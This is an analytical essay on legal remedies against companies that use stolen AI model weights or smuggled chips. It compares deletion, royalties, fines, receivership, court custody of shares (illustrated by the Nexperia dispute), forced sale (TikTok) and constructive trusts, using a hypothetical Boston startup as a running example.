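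Suppose a licence to a closed model would have cost $10 million, and one unlicensed user in four is caught. If those caught pay only the $10 million, unlicensed users pay $2.5 million on average for something worth $10 million. The award would have to be $40 million to remove that advantage. Prison sentences add to deterrence, but sometimes only a little. Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reports a sentence of a year and a day for conspiring to send AI chips to China.

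Deletion alone can also cost the holder little, because models lose value quickly. If stolen weights earn their holder $12 million in the first year, $6 million in the second and $1 million in the third, deletion after two years costs the holder $1 million and leaves them the $18 million already earned. A deletion order should therefore come with payment for past use. For future use, a court can either forbid it or allow it in return for a royalty.

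A royalty is easiest to justify for a good-faith holder like the Boston startup, because the developer already sells access to its model and can be compensated in cash. The developer can object that it never agreed to let anyone hold its weights, and that each additional holder makes another leak more likely. A judge could partly address this by ordering the startup to move to the developer's hosted service, or to encrypted weights on an approved machine, within a few months. A royalty is hard to justify when the holder stole the weights, or when the model is so dangerous that the developer would not have licensed it at any price.

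Nobody is owed a royalty for a model trained on smuggled chips, but the government can impose large fines on the company. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials over $126 million of chip-making equipment shipped to China, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows when BIS sets a civil fine by value. But a fine doesn't undo the gain in military or commercial capability that the export rule exists to prevent, and a state-backed developer may not mind paying it.

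Supporters of deletion would argue that no other remedy takes away the model the chips were smuggled to train. But the engineers' work and the data may have been lawful, the chips may have done only part of the training, and customers abroad may depend on the model. Deletion seems proportionate if the company knowingly used smuggled chips for most of the training and the model has not spread. Once the company has published the weights, deleting its own copy would leave everyone else's in use, whereas a fine would at least cost it money.

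## What company law does when an owner loses the right to control

Deleting a model destroys its value, and a fine leaves the model with whoever misused it. Company law gives courts and governments another option, which is to leave a valuable business intact but take away its owner's power over it.

### Owning a company and running it

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the shareholders of America's largest companies owned them without controlling them. The telephone company AT&T had more than half a million shareholders, and the largest held less than 1 per cent of the shares. No shareholder could realistically outvote the managers, who in practice chose the board that was supposed to supervise them. Berle and Means classed 44 per cent of the 200 largest non-financial companies as controlled by their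 managers in this way.

AT&T's shareholders gradually lost control as the shares spread among more people, but they still received dividends and could sell their shares. A court or legislature can also deliberately separate control from these other rights, usually because one dominant owner has abused control or might do so. It has at least five ways to do this, some of which also take the owner's property.

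| Device | What the owner or holder loses | Who decides | What happens to the property | How innocent parties fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter revocation | The company's legal existence | A court, at the state's request | A trustee or receiver sells it and pays the debts | Creditors come before shareholders; staff and customers lose the business |
| Receivership | The managers' power over the business | A court, usually at the request of a creditor or regulator | It stays the company's, but the receiver can run or sell it | Creditors share by rank; customers may keep their service |
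| Suspension of a director and custody of shares | The director's post and the owner's votes | A court, at the request of people with a stake in the company | The owner keeps the shares, and the company keeps its assets | The business should continue |
| Forced divestiture | The right to keep a controlling stake | A legislature or government, subject to court review | The owner has to sell but keeps the price | Users keep the service if the sale succeeds |
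| Constructive trust | The benefit of particular property | A court, at the request of the person wronged | The holder has to hand over the property or what it earned | Good-faith buyers are usually safe; other creditors may get less |

To compare them, take the Boston startup whose transcription service runs on stolen weights. Suppose it is a Delaware company, its founder owns 70 per cent of the shares, and two investment funds own the rest. The model's developer sent the founder a letter with proof of the theft. The founder hid the letter from the funds and kept the service running for another year.

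No court appears to have used any of the five devices in a case about stolen weights. Applying them to the startup is an inference from cases about other kinds of property.

### Revoking the company's charter

A company comes into existence when a state accepts its charter, and the state can take the charter back. The traditional procedure is *quo warranto*, Latin for "by what authority". English kings used it to make people justify the public powers they claimed. Under section 284 of Delaware's company law, the Court of Chancery can revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of the company's powers. The developer could ask the state's attorney general to bring such a case but couldn't bring one itself.

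Courts reserve revocation for serious and persistent wrongdoing. A year of knowingly selling a service built on a stolen model might qualify, but a judge could reasonably decide that an ordinary trade-secret lawsuit was enough.

Revoking the startup's charter would also do little to stop the product. In 1890 New York's highest court upheld the revocation of the North River Sugar Refining Company's charter because the company had joined a trust that controlled most American sugar refining. The trust reorganised as a New Jersey company the following year and went on refining sugar. The startup's founder could do the same more easily, by registering a new company and copying the weights to its servers. The founder would still be personally liable to the developer, but the two funds would lose a working business, and the hospitals would have to find another supplier.

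### Putting a receiver in charge

A receiver is a person a court appoints to take over a business or its assets. Managers must give the receiver the bank accounts, contracts and passwords or risk punishment for contempt of court. The US Federal Trade Commission often asks for receivers in fraud cases, and judges commonly tell the receiver to report whether the business can run lawfully at a profit.

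The startup's receiver couldn't leave the service as it was, because federal law requires a receiver to obey the law of the state where the property is, and Massachusetts protects trade secrets. To keep the service running while the engineers moved it to a licensed model, the receiver would need the developer's consent or a short transition period from the judge.

This would preserve most of the value. Suppose a buyer would pay $20 million for the service once it runs on a licensed model. The receiver's costs are $1.5 million, a bank is owed $4 million, and the developer has won $10 million in damages. That leaves

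20 − 1.5 − 4 − 10 = $4.5 million

for the shareholders, of which the two funds would get $1.35 million. If the receiver closed the service instead and sold the office equipment for $1 million, the costs and the bank would take all of it. The developer would get nothing, so it also benefits from keeping the business alive.

Receivership is therefore the best of the five at preserving value, and it would also shut down the stolen model on every machine the receiver controls. It would not reach a copy on the founder's own disk. It may also come late, because judges regard it as a drastic step, and a developer with only a claim for damages would usually have to win that claim first. Delaware also lets a shareholder or creditor ask for a receiver once a company is insolvent, and a large damages award might make it insolvent.

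### How a Dutch court took control of Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019 and holds it through a subsidiary, Yuching Holding. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

In December 2024 the US government put Wingtech on the Entity List. BIS extended the list in September 2025, which brought Nexperia under the same restrictions because Wingtech owned it. The Dutch government was also worried that Zhang was improperly moving assets, money and technology abroad. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to keep Nexperia's production available to Europe, according to the government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

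Members of Nexperia's management had separately complained to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that deals with company disputes. On 1 October the judges suspended Zhang without first hearing from Wingtech. According to *Nexperia* (Hennis, 2025), a Dutch lawyer's account, the chamber had never before granted immediate relief without a hearing. In its ruling of 7 October, the chamber described a conflict of interest in which Zhang had pushed Nexperia to order up to $200 million of silicon wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, from a factory he controlled, although Nexperia needed at most $80 million's worth.

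The Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and transferred every Nexperia share except one to an administrator. Its *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that the shares "are and remain the property of Yuching Holding", which has lost only its majority of votes while the proceedings last. Yuching kept one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information.

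Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court on 26 November 2025. According to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*, the company objected to the Dutch state's role and to judges making the first decisions in a single day without hearing its arguments. The lower court says the minister's order played no role in its decision. Wingtech's complaint about not being heard is the stronger one, although an owner with advance warning could have used the time to move money or technology.

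On 11 February 2026 the chamber ordered a full investigation and kept the measures in place. It found valid reasons to doubt how Zhang had run the company, including signs that he had changed its strategy without consulting colleagues as sanctions approached. It has not yet decided whether there was mismanagement.

### When the Chinese factories stopped obeying

Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). European factories sent wafers there for assembly and testing. Nexperia (2026) said in a May statement that after the court acted in October 2025, the managers in China ignored instructions, refused to pay other parts of the group and opened unauthorised bank accounts. It also accused them of taking the company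 seals, the stamps that make documents binding in China.

Nexperia's head office stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant. China had blocked exports of the finished chips, and The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda had to halt production of some cars. China lifted the block after President Trump met Xi Jinping in late October. The Dutch minister suspended his own order on 19 November as a gesture of goodwill, but the court's measures stayed in force.

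Head office had two practical ways to put pressure on the Chinese units, the supply of wafers and the Chinese staff's software accounts, and the units replaced both within a year. China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026) reports that they began mass production on larger Chinese wafers less than 11 months after losing their supply. The employees' accounts were blocked in March 2026, and by the end of August the units were running their own new SAP business system, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*. In November their chief executive claimed to have a complete local supply chain, although ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026) notes that the company was still moving existing products to it.

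These accounts come from the Chinese managers and state media, who have reason to exaggerate, but Nexperia's own conduct supports the main point. In November 2026 it sued Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese units for $2 billion. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* says Nexperia sued partly because they had built a separate supply chain that competed with the company.

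By then Wingtech still owned Nexperia but couldn't direct it, while Nexperia still owned its Chinese subsidiaries but couldn't direct them. The two sides had each gone to court at home:

- In August 2026 a Dongguan court froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports. Wingtech had sued for 8 billion yuan, and the case has not gone to trial.
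- On 2 November the Dongguan court barred Nexperia and several of its managers from selling shares, assets or intellectual property. ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026) gives the penalty as 100,000 yuan a day, about $15,000.
- On the same day a court in The Hague barred the main Chinese unit from using a Chinese judgment in the EU to limit Nexperia's patent and trademark rights, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).
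- On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia. Most breaches cost €5 million each or per day, up to €100 million for each obligation and €300 million overall, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

At €5 million a day, Wingtech would reach the limit for one obligation in 20 days. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* reports that Wingtech says it will appeal and that the order has no legal effect in China. Wingtech can't ignore the fines altogether, because Nexperia could try to collect them from its property in the Netherlands, including its Nexperia shares. The managers in Dongguan have much less to lose in the Netherlands.

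### Whether custody is still temporary

The court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials proposed a "Two Circles" plan that would leave it with the Chinese business and only a minority stake in the rest. It calls this expropriation. The officials deny wanting to expropriate anybody and say they have decided nothing. They also argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia, because export controls in several countries depend on who owns it.

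The argument about export controls has some force, but it concerns Wingtech's nationality and place on a US list more than anything Zhang did. A court can suspend an owner's votes to protect a company from bad management, but the need for that protection is a weaker reason to force a sale. Wingtech's ownership also means less the longer custody lasts.

Wingtech still has some of an owner's rights. Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia-eigenaar mag bestuurders onder ede verhoren* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a court in Arnhem let it question Nexperia's directors under oath, though only about the repayment of a loan. Ordinary Wingtech shareholders have lost heavily in a dispute they didn't cause. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that the shares lost more than 70 per cent of their value in 2026, and that the auditor couldn't verify 57 per cent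 of Wingtech's assets, most of them in Nexperia companies it can't enter.

If the Boston startup were Dutch, a court could suspend the founder, put the 70 per cent stake with an administrator, and appoint a director who switched the service to a licensed model. The funds would keep their investment and the hospitals would keep their supplier. An American court would probably move more slowly. Delaware's Court of Chancery can remove a director, but generally only after another court has convicted the director of a related felony or found that the director breached the duty of loyalty.

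Custody stops use of the stolen model only if the people who hold the passwords accept the new director. Nexperia's Chinese units needed months to find new wafers after they broke away, but engineers who left the startup with a copy of the weights would only need to rent chips, which they could do within hours.

### TikTok and the forced sale

The US Congress took a different approach with TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. A law of April 2024 gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell its American business. After that date, the law barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or supporting the app in the United States. A company that did so could owe up to $5,000 for each user who got or kept the app with its help. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum penalty was $850 billion.

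The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok went offline in the United States on the evening of the 18th and returned the next day, after President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until 13 February. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but Trump postponed enforcement for about a year.

The sale closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15 per cent of a new American company, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent at which the law would treat the app as foreign-controlled. The recommendation algorithm was the hardest part to transfer. China had put such technology on its export control list in 2020, so ByteDance needed Beijing's approval to hand it over. Under the deal, the new company licenses the algorithm from ByteDance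 and retrains it on American users' data. Users kept the service, but the new company still depends on ByteDance for the technology that makes it popular.

A forced sale of the founder's shares would preserve the startup's value, but the company would still be running on stolen weights. Its product would be lawful only if the buyer were the developer or had a licence from the developer. The founder would also keep the sale price unless a court took it to pay damages. Congress would have to pass a new law to allow such a sale, because the TikTok law covers only apps that foreign adversaries control, and American courts have no general power to order the sale of a company for using a trade secret.

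### Holding property for the person wronged

Under a constructive trust, a court treats someone who gained property wrongfully as holding it for the person they wronged. The holder may be the legal owner but has to hand the property over. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer had promised to submit his writing to the agency for review but published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The Supreme Court put all his profits from the book in trust for the government, even though the government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

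The developer could ask for a trust over what the startup earned from the service after the letter arrived. Earlier earnings would be harder to claim, because the startup had paid for the weights in good faith. A trust is worth more than ordinary damages if the startup goes bankrupt. If the startup has $6 million left and the developer can trace $5 million of it to the service, the developer would take that share first. The bank, suppliers and unpaid staff would split the remaining $1 million, subject to any security the bank held. In 1994 one federal appeals court largely refused to recognise such trusts in bankruptcy because they are hard on suppliers who did nothing wrong.

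A constructive trust would not stop the product, because the startup, unlike a thief ordered to return a painting, could hand over the weights and keep a copy. The developer would need a separate order to stop the startup from using them. A trust works better for a patent, because a holder who transfers it no longer owns it. In *Richardson v. Suzuki* (1989), a US appeals court held that an inventor was entitled to patents Suzuki had obtained on his work.

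### A company needs the law and a file does not

Companies, shares, votes and patents exist because the law recognises them. When the Dutch court transferred Nexperia's shares to an administrator, nobody had to physically collect anything, because a judge can change who is legally a shareholder. The judges had no such power over the factory in Dongguan, where people had to choose whether to follow instructions. Similarly, a model runs on chips and electricity regardless of who a court decides owns it.

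Berle and Means wrote about shareholders, and the Dutch judges wrote about a chipmaker. Extending their distinctions to model weights is a new argument. A serious objection is that weights, unlike a company, are a file, so the startup's founder can lose the shares, the job and the company and still run the model at home.

One reply is that a business gains little from running a model it can't sell. Selling requires a host, a way to take payment and perhaps a place in an app store, and the law can reach all of those. In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu showed that governments control online activity mainly through local intermediaries such as internet providers and banks. Kirill Levchenko and colleagues found in *Click Trajectories* (2011) that a handful of banks handled payments for 95 per cent of the medicines, fake luxury goods and software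 they saw advertised in spam. The threat to hosts and app stores was also enough to take TikTok offline for a night, without any change to the app's code.

After WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables in late 2010, Amazon stopped hosting it, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling its donations. WikiLeaks said it lost 95 per cent of its revenue, but volunteers copied the site to more than a thousand other addresses and the cables stayed online. The companies acted without a court order, which is a warning that pressure from service providers can easily reach a publisher that no court has found to have broken the law.

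The reply is strong for the Boston startup, because hospitals need a contract, a supplier that meets privacy rules and an invoice they can pay. A founder who kept the weights after losing the company would struggle to sell to any of them. The reply is much weaker against somebody who gives the model away, or against a company that sells in a country where the courts of the developer's country have no authority over banks and hosting companies. A military laboratory that runs the weights on its own chips for its own staff has no customers, payments or app store to lose.
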